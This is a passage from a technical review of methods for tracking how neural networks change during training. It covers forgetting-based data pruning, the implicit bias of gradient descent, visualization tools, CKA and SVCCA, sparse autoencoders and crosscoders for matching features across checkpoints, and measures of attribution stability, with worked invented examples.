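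Deleting the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10 or 90% of MNIST barely reduced accuracy. But at those levels the advantage over random deletion was only about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less on MNIST. Two points can still matter, since the ResNet-18 that Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a test error of only 4%. Reversing the ranking, so that the supposedly most important images were deleted first, made little difference under moderate deletion, which casts more doubt on the scores than their small advantage does. When very little data remained, the reversed ranking did better than the original, and random selection did best.

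Freese and Theunissen suggest that an image's value for training depends on which other images remain. One clear 7 among thousands is redundant, but if a method deletes all the clear 7s, the network has no typical 7s to learn from. This is consistent with the results on WinoGrande, where training on small subsets of ambiguous examples failed.

With 30% of the labels wrong, both scores failed completely, because deleting images in the order they gave removed the mislabelled ones last. Reversing the order removed those images first and initially raised accuracy. Anyone using these scores therefore needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong before deciding which end of the ranking to delete.

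Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Unreliability*, found the same weakness in medical scans. On OrganAMNIST, a set of images of 11 organs, a network trained on the 0.5% of images with the highest forgetting scores reached 10.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for one trained on a random 0.5%. With 20% of the images, the two methods gave about the same accuracy.

Their own method adds the forgetting frequency to the variance of the network's confidence over ten consecutive epochs, and it reached 87.4% accuracy with 0.5% of the images. On a related dataset, with 2% of the images, the variance alone gave 74.1% accuracy, forgetting frequency alone gave 47.7%, and the combination gave 77.2%. Confidence in this method measures the network's total evidence for all the classes, so it differs from true-label confidence.

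This success seems to conflict with the failure of small ambiguous subsets. The difference may have arisen because Liang and colleagues searched for the best ten-epoch window for each dataset and subset size. If an image's confidence varies in an early window, the network may just be learning it quickly, so an early window could select fairly easy images. The search also gives the method an advantage over scores that have nothing to tune.

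*Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) looks for typical curves instead of unstable ones. It records how each example's loss changes from one checkpoint to the next, correlates these changes with the average changes for held-out images of the same class, and keeps the examples with the highest correlations. An easy 7 would usually score well because its loss falls when the class average falls, while the ambiguous 7 would score badly because its curve zigzags.

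On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, image collections with 100 and 1,000 classes, this method usually matched or beat the alternatives, including forgetting and EL2N. Using only the first 30 of 90 checkpoints gave nearly the same accuracy. The method selected worse data when Nagaraj and colleagues filled the held-out set with atypical examples, so the held-out images have to be representative.

There is less evidence for using learning patterns to choose data for a second round of training. Vassef and colleagues sorted examples into six groups, including always correct, learned early, learned late and never learned, and used the groups to choose data for further fine-tuning of language models. Accuracy on unfamiliar data improved for some tasks and fell for others, mostly by less than two points. They picked the best of six selection rules by its accuracy on some of the same test sets, so even these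 gains may be overstated.

### Why confidence keeps rising after the answer is right

The classifier gets the easy 7 right from the first epoch, but its confidence still climbs from 0.70 to 0.99 because training can keep lowering the loss on an example that is already classified correctly. With two classes, let m be the correct logit minus the other logit. The confidence in the true label is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero.

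A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right, so that every m is positive. Doubling that classifier's weights doubles every m and lowers the loss on every example, however large the weights already are. No finite weights therefore minimize the loss, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights throughout training.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this growth is logarithmic. After a large number of steps t, the weights are approximately ŵ × ln t, where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a lead of at least 1. The direction of ŵ gives the boundary with the widest margin.

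The training examples nearest the boundary have a lead of exactly 1 under ŵ, so their lead after t steps is about ln t and their confidence is about t / (t + 1). If we ignore the smaller terms, their confidence is 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. For a new example on the wrong side of the boundary, with a lead of −0.5 under ŵ, the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 0.91 to 0.99 over the same period.

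The proof covers linear classifiers, including those with many classes, and some cases in which only one layer of a deep network is training. It also assumes plain gradient descent. But Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a whole convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
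| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network became more accurate on validation images, which it does not train on. It also became much more confident in the mistakes it still made, and its average loss across all validation images more than doubled. Those losses correspond to a typical true-label confidence (the geometric mean) of 0.59 at epoch 50 and 0.31 at epoch 4,000.

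A confidence of 0.99 late in training therefore reflects how long training has lasted as well as how clear the image is. It doesn't show that the label is right, since a network large enough to memorise its training set will also become confident in wrong labels. Logit gaps have the same problem because they also grow with the weights. Dividing an example's gap by the typical gap at the same checkpoint removes much of the growth shared across examples, and a penalty on large weights can stop that growth altogether. Some of the late change is still real improvement, because the decision boundary continues to move slowly towards the widest margin.

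### Watching examples move between classes

An accuracy curve combines all the classes, so new errors can cancel out corrected ones. If the classifier stops mistaking fifty 7s for 2s in one epoch but starts mistaking fifty other 7s for 1s, its accuracy stays the same.

*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool of the same name that shows this exchange. The tool starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many examples of each true class the classifier assigned to each predicted class, and shows how every count changes over training. In the example, the number of 7s classified as 2 would fall and the number classified as 1 would rise. The tool can also compare several models or datasets over the same epochs.

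These counts don't identify individual images, so if fifty 7s are classified as 1s at two successive epochs, they may be the same fifty images or fifty different ones. *InstanceFlow* (Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit, 2020) distinguishes these cases by drawing bands between the classes at successive epochs, whose widths show how many images moved. Users can also trace single images and rank them by the share of epochs with a wrong prediction, the number of different classes predicted, or how often the prediction changed. The ambiguous 7 from the earlier table was misclassified in half of its epochs, and its predicted class changed between every two successive epochs, while the mislabelled digit was always counted as wrong and its prediction never changed.

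Pühringer and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small CIFAR-10 network that confused cars with trucks. They searched for car images that the network often misclassified but assigned few different labels, and the top results were old, bulky cars. The network had classified these correctly in early epochs, then switched to "truck" for one after another. It misclassified many modern cars at first, but later classified them correctly and consistently. A rising accuracy curve would not show that the network got worse on old cars while improving on modern ones.

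*DeepVisualInsight*, by Yang, Lin and colleagues, shows how close an image is to changing class, which neither of the previous tools does. It draws a map for each checkpoint, with images as points, classes as coloured territories, and white borders where the classifier is undecided. A small network compresses the classifier's 512 late-layer features into two coordinates. A second network turns any point on the map back into features, which the classifier uses to determine the point's colour. Each epoch's map starts from the previous one, with a penalty for changing the mapping, to keep the layout from shifting for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

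Yang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and tracked the images on a two-dimensional map over 200 epochs of training. Correctly labelled images moved into the region of their label within the first few epochs. Mislabelled images stayed in the region of their original class until late in training, then moved to the region of their assigned label. Training accuracy rose from 60% at epoch 10 to 88% at epoch 200, but some of the late gains came from fitting wrong labels, which the accuracy figure alone does not show. Distances on the map are approximate because two coordinates cannot preserve all the relations among 512 features. The maps also show where images moved but not what caused the movement, although Yang and colleagues describe the tool as showing "spatio-temporal causality".

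### Hard because of which feature?

Based on the pattern among the old cars, Pühringer and colleagues suggested that the network had come to rely on features of modern cars. This is plausible, but the predictions alone cannot confirm it, because the old cars' shape, colours or photo backgrounds could each have caused the same shift from "car" to "truck". Similarly, two 7s could have identical confidence curves even if one has a faint top stroke and the other has an unusual slant.

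In permuted MNIST, which shuffles the pixels but keeps their values and the labels, 75.3% of digits are unforgettable, compared with 91.7% in the original. Toneva and colleagues explain that the shuffle breaks up local features, such as the horizontal bar of a 7, which convolutional filters are good at detecting. The forgetting counts show that the digits became harder, but the explanation comes from knowing what the shuffle did to the images. Ordinary training data has no such known change, so Li and colleagues' I2X method clusters confidence changes and compares them with changes in features.

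## How can a feature be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

Linking a change in confidence to a change in features requires recognising the same feature at two checkpoints. A network's units keep their numbers during training, but the weights that feed into them change. Unit 17 might respond to the top stroke of a 7 at epoch 1 but to a slanted line at epoch 5, when a combination of units 4 and 60 responds to the top stroke instead. A plot of unit 17's activity would then show two different features as one curve, and the top stroke would seem to have lost its importance.

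Barez and colleagues call the difficulty of following a feature between checkpoints the correspondence problem. A tool fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another, and they think methods for studying training differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### Comparing whole layers

One way around the problem is to compare entire layers. A researcher runs the probe set through two checkpoints and records the activity of every unit in a layer. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per unit. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compare the tables in three steps:

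1. In each table, find the directions (weighted combinations of units) along which activity varies most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
2. Find the combination of X's directions and the combination of Y's directions that correlate most strongly. Then find the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. Average the correlations.

Because step 2 can use any combination of units, it doesn't matter which unit carries which pattern. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of two CIFAR-10 networks during training with its final form. As in Zeiler and Fergus's network, layers near the input generally settled first, although the very top layers were an exception. The team then froze the layers one by one during training, from the bottom up. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images, which suggests that the frozen layers had little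 left to learn.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a more common measure today. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and is high when pairs of images that produce similar activity at one checkpoint also do so at the other. Rotating all the directions together, or multiplying all the activity by one factor, leaves it unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found that CKA reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights, which the correlation method in step 2 did not.

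Neither score shows which features two layers share. In an invented example with four images, unit 1 responds to a top stroke and has activities 3, 3, −3, −3. Unit 2 responds to slant and has activities 1, −1, 1, −1. The table shows two possible later checkpoints.

| Later checkpoint | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line thickness replaces slant | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
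| Same features, strengths exchanged | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the network has lost one of its two features, but CKA is still almost 1 because it gives more weight to directions with more variance, and the stroke has nine times the variance of the slant. SVCCA weights both directions equally, so the loss lowers its score. But if the stroke's activity had been ten times as strong as the slant's, the stroke alone would have accounted for 99% of the variance, so step 1 would have discarded the slant and SVCCA would have been 1.00 too.

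The second case has a low CKA although both features are still there. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that even two networks that compute the same function can have a linear CKA close to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower the score between otherwise identical layers. Small probe sets can inflate CKA (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026)). These scores are useful for detecting when a layer changes, but they don't identify what changed in it.

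### Probes for labelled features

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activity to predict a label, such as whether a digit has a top stroke. Researchers can train a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether the stroke can be read from the layer along any direction, or reuse the probe from epoch 1 to test whether it can still be read along the same direction. If the layer first encodes the stroke in unit 17 and later in units 4 and 60 instead, the old probe fails but a new one succeeds.

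Random weights preserve some of the information in the pixels, so a probe may do fairly well even on the untrained network. That accuracy is the baseline for later checkpoints. Accuracy well above the baseline shows that the information is available, but the classifier may not use it.

The greater limitation for tracking is that probes need labels. Someone has to think of the top stroke and mark the images that contain one. This works well for known categories, including the superclasses that some researchers have probed layer by layer, but a probe cannot find a feature nobody has thought of.

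### Matching features one at a time

Sparse autoencoders are used to find features without labels. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow features across epochs and layers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. In the network studied, the CLS token is 192 numbers at each of 12 layers.

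The autoencoder rewrites these 192 numbers, x, as a longer code, z, and then tries to reconstruct x from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the W's and b's are weights that the autoencoder learns. The code has 960 units, but the method keeps only the strongest, an average of 32 per image, and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Järve and colleagues treat each unit as a candidate feature, whether or not a person can interpret it. A unit's activation profile is the list of its activity on every test image, in order.

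They compare profiles with Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and then calculates an ordinary correlation. A feature from a reference checkpoint and layer gets two scores at every other checkpoint and layer:

- **The fixed score.** Apply the reference autoencoder to the other checkpoint's activity, and correlate the unit's new profile with its original one.
- **The independent score.** Train a new autoencoder at the other checkpoint, correlate the original profile with those of all its units, and take the highest correlation.

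The final score is the larger of the two. An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and at the reference checkpoint one carries the top stroke and the other carries slant. Five test images have these profiles:

| Candidate feature | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top stroke | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Slant | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
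| Top stroke of a crossed 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Top stroke of an uncrossed 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the stroke and slant exchange neurons during training, the stroke's direction rotates by 90 degrees. The fixed autoencoder still reads the stroke's old neuron, which now carries slant, so it scores zero, the correlation between the first two rows. A new autoencoder can find the stroke in its new neuron and score 1.

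Now suppose the network stays the same, but the new autoencoder uses one unit for crossed 7s and another for uncrossed 7s. The fixed score is 1, but the independent score is only 0.41 because neither unit's profile matches the original well.

| Change | Fixed score | Independent score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature rotates | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The feature splits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
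| The feature rotates and splits | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Taking the maximum can still follow the feature when either failure occurs alone, but not when both occur together. It also tends to overstate persistence, because a second score can only raise the result and the best of up to 960 candidates may match partly by chance. Järve and colleagues also warn about ties. With 32 of 960 units active per image, the average unit is zero for about 97% of images, which all share the lowest rank.

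### Features that move between layers

Järve and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k and another on Mixed 10, which groups ImageNet images into ten broad classes. The networks reached 72.55% and 86.37% accuracy, respectively. The team computed the profiles from 50,000 test images for ImageNet-1k and 2,700 for Mixed 10. They compared each reference epoch with every epoch within about 50 of it and with every tenth epoch elsewhere. For ImageNet-1k, training the autoencoders and comparing their features took about 192 hours on one H200, a data-centre processor.

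To summarise a feature's history, they first discard every score below half of the feature's best score away from the reference point. The feature emerges when its score first stays above this threshold for three consecutive checkpoints. It disappears when its score stays below the threshold for five consecutive checkpoints and never rises above it again for a lasting period. The feature's centre at each epoch is the average of the layer numbers still above the threshold, weighted towards layers with higher scores.

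Suppose a feature's threshold is 0.4. Early in training it scores 0.7 in layer 8 and 0.6 in layer 7, so its centre is about 7.5. Late in training it scores 0.8 in layer 5 and 0.5 in layer 6, so its centre is about 5.4. The feature has moved about two layers towards the input. Järve and colleagues count a move of more than one layer as migration, unless the feature is spread widely across layers. They call a feature stable if it moves less than half a layer and spends at least 70% of its weighted lifetime within one layer of its main position.

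Features migrated mostly early in training and mostly towards the input. At any reference point, no more than about 4% of features migrated deeper. In the regions with the strongest movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers towards the input. The affected layers were mainly early ones for ImageNet-1k and later ones for Mixed 10. Deep layers became stable first and had a larger share of stable features. Some early-layer features lasted a long time without staying in one place, while features found in middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived.

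Features that respond mainly to one class became more common. The table gives counts for features from four reference epochs on ImageNet-1k.

| Reference epoch | Active features | Specific to one class | Specific to a superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 (2%) |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 (3%) |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 (3%) |

A feature counts as specific to one class if its normalised activity for that class is more than twice its activity for any other. An autoencoder with 960 units can't give each of 1,000 classes its own unit, so the share of class-specific features depends partly on the autoencoder's size. Järve and colleagues found no clear relation between a feature's type and its migration.

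The finding that deep layers stabilise first seems to contradict Raghu and colleagues, who found that layers near the input settle first. But the two studies used different kinds of network and measured different things. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to measure how close a layer is to its own final form, whereas Järve and colleagues measure whether a feature stays in the same layer. An early layer could reach its final form quickly and still contain features that are easiest to detect in other layers at other epochs.

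"Migration" also depends on where a feature can be detected. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so a pattern computed in layer 3 may still be readable in layer 8. The centre may move towards the input because an early layer has begun to compute the pattern, or because the pattern has become harder to read in the deeper layers. Järve and colleagues did not switch off features to see which layer the classifier depended on. Their threshold also adapts to each feature, so a feature whose best match is only 0.2 still gets a centre and a path through the layers.

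### Life histories in language models

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features more strictly. They studied two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. These models predict the next piece of a text and are not classifiers, so the results may not carry over to image classes. They trained a new autoencoder for each of four layers at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000.

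Instead of letting every old feature choose its best match, they used Hungarian matching, which pairs features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. Suppose old features P and Q have these correlations with new features R and S:

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both P and Q match R best, so matching each feature separately would merge the two into one. Hungarian matching instead chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, so it pairs P with S and Q with R, which gives 1.6 rather than 1.0. Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. An old feature left without a partner counts as a death, and a new one as a birth. If a feature splits in two, this method records at least one birth, even if the model hasn't changed.

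A small group of features, 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, kept their matches in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Features that responded to many different contexts at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted until the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

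The main finding is that what these features respond to settles before their effect on later computation does. At step 1,000, their activity across a fixed sample of text already correlated highly with their final activity. Their decoder directions, which determine what each feature adds to the layer, were still almost unrelated to the final ones and kept changing for most of training.

The method accounts for part of this result. Stecher and colleagues match features by their activity, so a feature whose activity changed a lot would count as one death and one birth, and would never join the group. The method also partly explains the early dates. When they required a match at all six checkpoints, that rule guaranteed that all 37 remaining features were present at step 1,000.

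The team also tested the directions by replacing the persistent features' final decoder directions in the finished models with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. Removing the features' variation altogether raised it slightly less, by 0.90 and 0.52. A rise of 0.90 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

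The old directions don't work in the finished models. But this is weaker evidence that the features lacked a settled effect at step 1,000, because the later layers have also changed since then. If a feature and the layers that use it rotate together, the feature's effect stays the same, yet putting back the old direction would still do damage. Testing the features' effect at step 1,000 would require removing them from that checkpoint.

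Removing equally prominent but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57 in the smaller model and 0.14 in the larger one. The difference from removing persistent features is clear in the larger model, but the confidence intervals overlap in the smaller one. In the smaller model, nearly all of the increase in loss from removing persistent features came from 19 that responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing the other 32, which were easier to interpret, had almost no effect.

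### When the autoencoder changes instead of the network

A new autoencoder often finds different features even when the network has not changed, but all these histories depend on it finding the same ones. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds often share fewer than half of their features, although frequent and semantically clear features tend to recur. In vision models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that only 29% of features had a close match (a cosine above 0.7 between decoder directions) under another seed. The median cosine for the best match was 0.40.

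Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, offers a partial explanation. Early in an autoencoder's training, its units begin to specialise, and random differences in their starting weights help determine which direction each one takes. On a layer of Pythia-160M, Yang measured each unit's purity, meaning how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. Units in the top tenth for purity after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. Early differences therefore have a lasting effect on the set of features, and those differences change with the seed.

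So a low independent score between epochs 5 and 6 may reflect the use of a different autoencoder. The most direct control is to train two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint and match their features. Since the network is identical, any mismatch comes from the autoencoders, and only a larger mismatch between checkpoints is evidence that the network changed. The fixed score avoids this problem by using the same autoencoder on both checkpoints, which is another reason to combine the scores. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims would need several seeds.

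Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from three more random starts for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and most of these features still appeared early. This supports the general pattern, but similar totals don't show that the same features appeared in every run.

Another of their controls tested whether undertraining of the autoencoder explained a sharp drop in active features. In the last of the four layers they studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss continued to improve. An autoencoder with ten times as much training had 38 active features at the final step, instead of 37, so undertraining was not the reason. The layer's activity had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the original autoencoder reconstructed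 it so badly that substituting the reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing the layer's activity with its average. The count of surviving features is therefore weak evidence of what the layer still represented. A feature's disappearance is more informative if the autoencoder still reconstructs the layer well.

### One set of features for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activity x₁, x₂ and so on that an image produces at each checkpoint, combines them into a single code z, and reconstructs each checkpoint's activity with a separate decoder:

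z = ReLU(W_enc,1 x₁ + W_enc,2 x₂ + … + b_enc)

x̂ₜ = W_dec,t z + b_dec,t

Unit 17 of the code is the same unit at every checkpoint by construction. If its decoder vector gets shorter from one checkpoint to the next, the network represents the feature more weakly, and if the vector changes direction, the feature has rotated.

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) applied this to a vision transformer that showed catastrophic forgetting after learning CIFAR-10 as five successive two-class tasks. In the layer before the output, the decoder vectors of features that had been important for an old task generally became shorter, while their overlap with other features changed little. To test whether the network forgot because its output weights were still aligned with the features' old directions, the team built new output weights from the current decoder vectors.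 This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so they concluded that the shortening of the vectors was the main cause of the forgetting.

Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds, training one crosscoder for each. They did not test how much the results depend on the crosscoder's own random start, and they describe the findings as preliminary.

The shared code also limits what a crosscoder can detect. Each image has one value of z for all checkpoints, so a unit cannot respond to slant at epoch 1 and to a top stroke at epoch 5. A crosscoder would have to represent that change as one feature fading while another grows. It can follow changes in a feature's strength and direction, but not a gradual change in what the feature responds to. Activation profiles can reveal such a change. I2X also keeps its features fixed. It uses prototypes from the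 finished network, so a pattern that mattered only early in training may have no prototype.

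## When does the evidence a classifier relies on stop changing?

Features can move to other units or layers during training, so researchers may have to match them across checkpoints before comparing them. Attribution scores for parts of an input don't need this step, because the third word of a probe sentence, for example, is the same word at every checkpoint.

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Sahil Dhayalkar uses such scores to date the moment when a text classifier's evidence settles:

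1. At the end of each epoch, score every token (a word or part of a word) in every probe text. The model represents a token as a list of numbers. Multiply each number by the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to it, and add up the products.
2. Drop the signs and divide each score by the text's total, so that the scores become shares that add up to 1.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between a text's shares at this epoch and the previous one. The text's drift is 1 minus this correlation. It is 0 if the tokens keep the same order of importance, about 1 if the two orders are unrelated, and 2 if the order reverses.
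4. Average the drift over all the probe texts. D₂ is the average drift between epochs 1 and 2, D₃ the average between epochs 2 and 3, and so on.
5. Find the Reasoning Stabilization Point, which is the earliest epoch t at which drift is low for a short window. For a window of two epochs, the condition is (Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁) / 2 ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is the median of all the drift values in the run.

Here is an invented example for a film review with a positive label:

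| Token | Score, epoch 1 | Share | Score, epoch 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2 | 5% |
| film | 0.6 | 30% | 0.4 | 10% |
| is | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| quietly | −0.4 | 20% | 0.9 | 22.5% |
| brilliant | 0.7 | 35% | 2.4 | 60% |

Only "film" and "quietly" swap ranks, so the correlation is 0.9 and the drift is 0.1. The measure misses two larger changes. The share of "brilliant" rises from 35% to 60% without changing the order, and "quietly" switches from opposing the positive label to supporting it, which step 2 hides. If "the" and "is" had swapped ranks instead, the drift would also have been 0.1, although neither word matters much.

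### Why every run stabilised at epoch 3

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two tasks for five epochs, with three seeds for each combination of model and task. In SST-2, the model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In QNLI, it predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The probe set contained 500 validation examples.

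The stabilization point was epoch 3 in all 12 runs. Average accuracy at that epoch was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that the evidence stabilizes early and that further training brings only small gains. The largest gain, from 90.2% to 91.2% for DistilBERT on SST-2, still removed about a tenth of the remaining errors.

The formula nearly guarantees the agreement on epoch 3, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Five epochs give four drift values, whose median is the average of the middle two. If drift falls steadily, the middle two are D₃ and D₄. The window that starts at epoch 3 averages the same two values, so it always meets the threshold exactly. The window that starts at epoch 2 always fails, because it includes D₂ instead of the smaller D₄.

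The invented curves below show the effect. The last column uses a different rule and lists the first epoch from which drift stays at or below 0.20 for the rest of the run.

| Drift curve | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Median | Stabilization point | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fall | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| Later fall | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
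| Hardly any fall | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 3 | never |
| Steady rise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | never |

In the third row, the order of the tokens is almost unrelated from one epoch to the next, but the formula still returns 3. In the fourth, the evidence changes faster and faster, and the formula returns 2. With four drift values and a window of two, at least one pair of neighbouring values always averages no more than the median, so the formula can never indicate that a classifier has not settled.

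A curve can give 3 without falling steadily, as long as its first value is more than twice as large as each of the three that follow. Dhayalkar describes the plotted curves as an early drop followed by a period of low drift, which is the kind of curve that gives 3. The drop is evidence that the models' attributions changed less after the first comparison. The agreement among the runs adds little to this evidence, and the paper's text and table give no drift values to show how low the drift became.

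The result also depends on the length of the run. For a steadily falling curve, the formula gives epoch 6 in a ten-epoch run and epoch 11 in a twenty-epoch run, even if the first ten epochs are identical. The formula cannot show that evidence settles before accuracy does, because it also gives 3 when applied to accuracy gains that shrink from epoch to epoch.

Fixing a drift threshold before training would make it possible to test whether the evidence settles, and whether it settles sooner in some models than in others. One way to choose the threshold is to measure how much the rankings differ between finished models trained with different seeds, then require drift to stay well below that level until the end of training. The 12 runs could then produce different results, so it would be informative if they produced the same one.

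With only one checkpoint per epoch, even a good threshold would miss changes within the first epoch, which lasts more than 500 updates on SST-2. Low drift late in a run can also mean that the weights have almost stopped moving, as happens when the step size shrinks towards zero.

Dhayalkar also warns that longer training may have several stable phases. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a language model through fine-tuning. The model's attributions showed a similar pattern, shifting most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and noticeably again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Some of the early shift was to be expected, because the researchers had selected examples that the model got wrong at step 1,000.

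### How the choice of map and measure changes the answer

The same approach works for images, with image regions in place of tokens. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. They kept the pretrained layers frozen for the first ten epochs, then unfroze layers and fine-tuned them for the next ten. They then compared attribution maps from epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

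Elangovan and Ting made the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight, as Grad-CAM does, but calculates it differently. LayerCAM weights every cell of a feature map separately. To measure overlap, they marked the cells that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then divided the area marked at both epochs by the area marked at one or both. They also calculated the ordinary correlation between the two maps.

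| Network | LayerCAM overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ overlap | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable evidence with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. The networks and images are the same, so the difference comes from the attribution maps. The gap between the two methods is larger for some classes: on COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability should name the attribution method or hold for several of them.

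Their table also shows that the choice of comparison measure matters, because ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses their ranking by overlap for either kind of map. One possible reason is that two diffuse maps can overlap heavily without having similar patterns. If each map marks a random 80% of the picture, both mark about 64% of it and at least one marks 96%, so their overlap is 0.67 by chance. An overlap score therefore needs a baseline that accounts for how much of the picture the maps cover.

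### Changes that an average conceals

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of stability scores, one of which, ERI-M, compares checkpoints. For a single input, it takes the average distance Δ between the attributions at consecutive checkpoints and converts it into a score:

ERI-M = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Attributions that never change score 1, and an average distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8.

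Their most detailed checkpoint results come from a network that forecasts electricity demand in Norway, not a classifier. For this network, they use the same name for a different quantity. They average the attributions at each checkpoint, then calculate the cosine similarity between consecutive averages. Across ten seeds, the mean similarity was between 0.80 and 0.98 at most epochs, and the seeds differed less after epoch 50 than before. Validation loss reached its minimum by epoch 15 in every run, so the explanations were most consistent long after the forecasts were at their best.

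Averaging attributions across images before comparing checkpoints can hide a complete change in the evidence a classifier uses. In the invented example below, a classifier first recognises one 7 by its top stroke and another by its slant. Later, it recognises the first by its slant and the second by its top stroke. Each pair of numbers gives the attribution to the stroke and to the slant, in that order.

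| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Second 7 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Average of both | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

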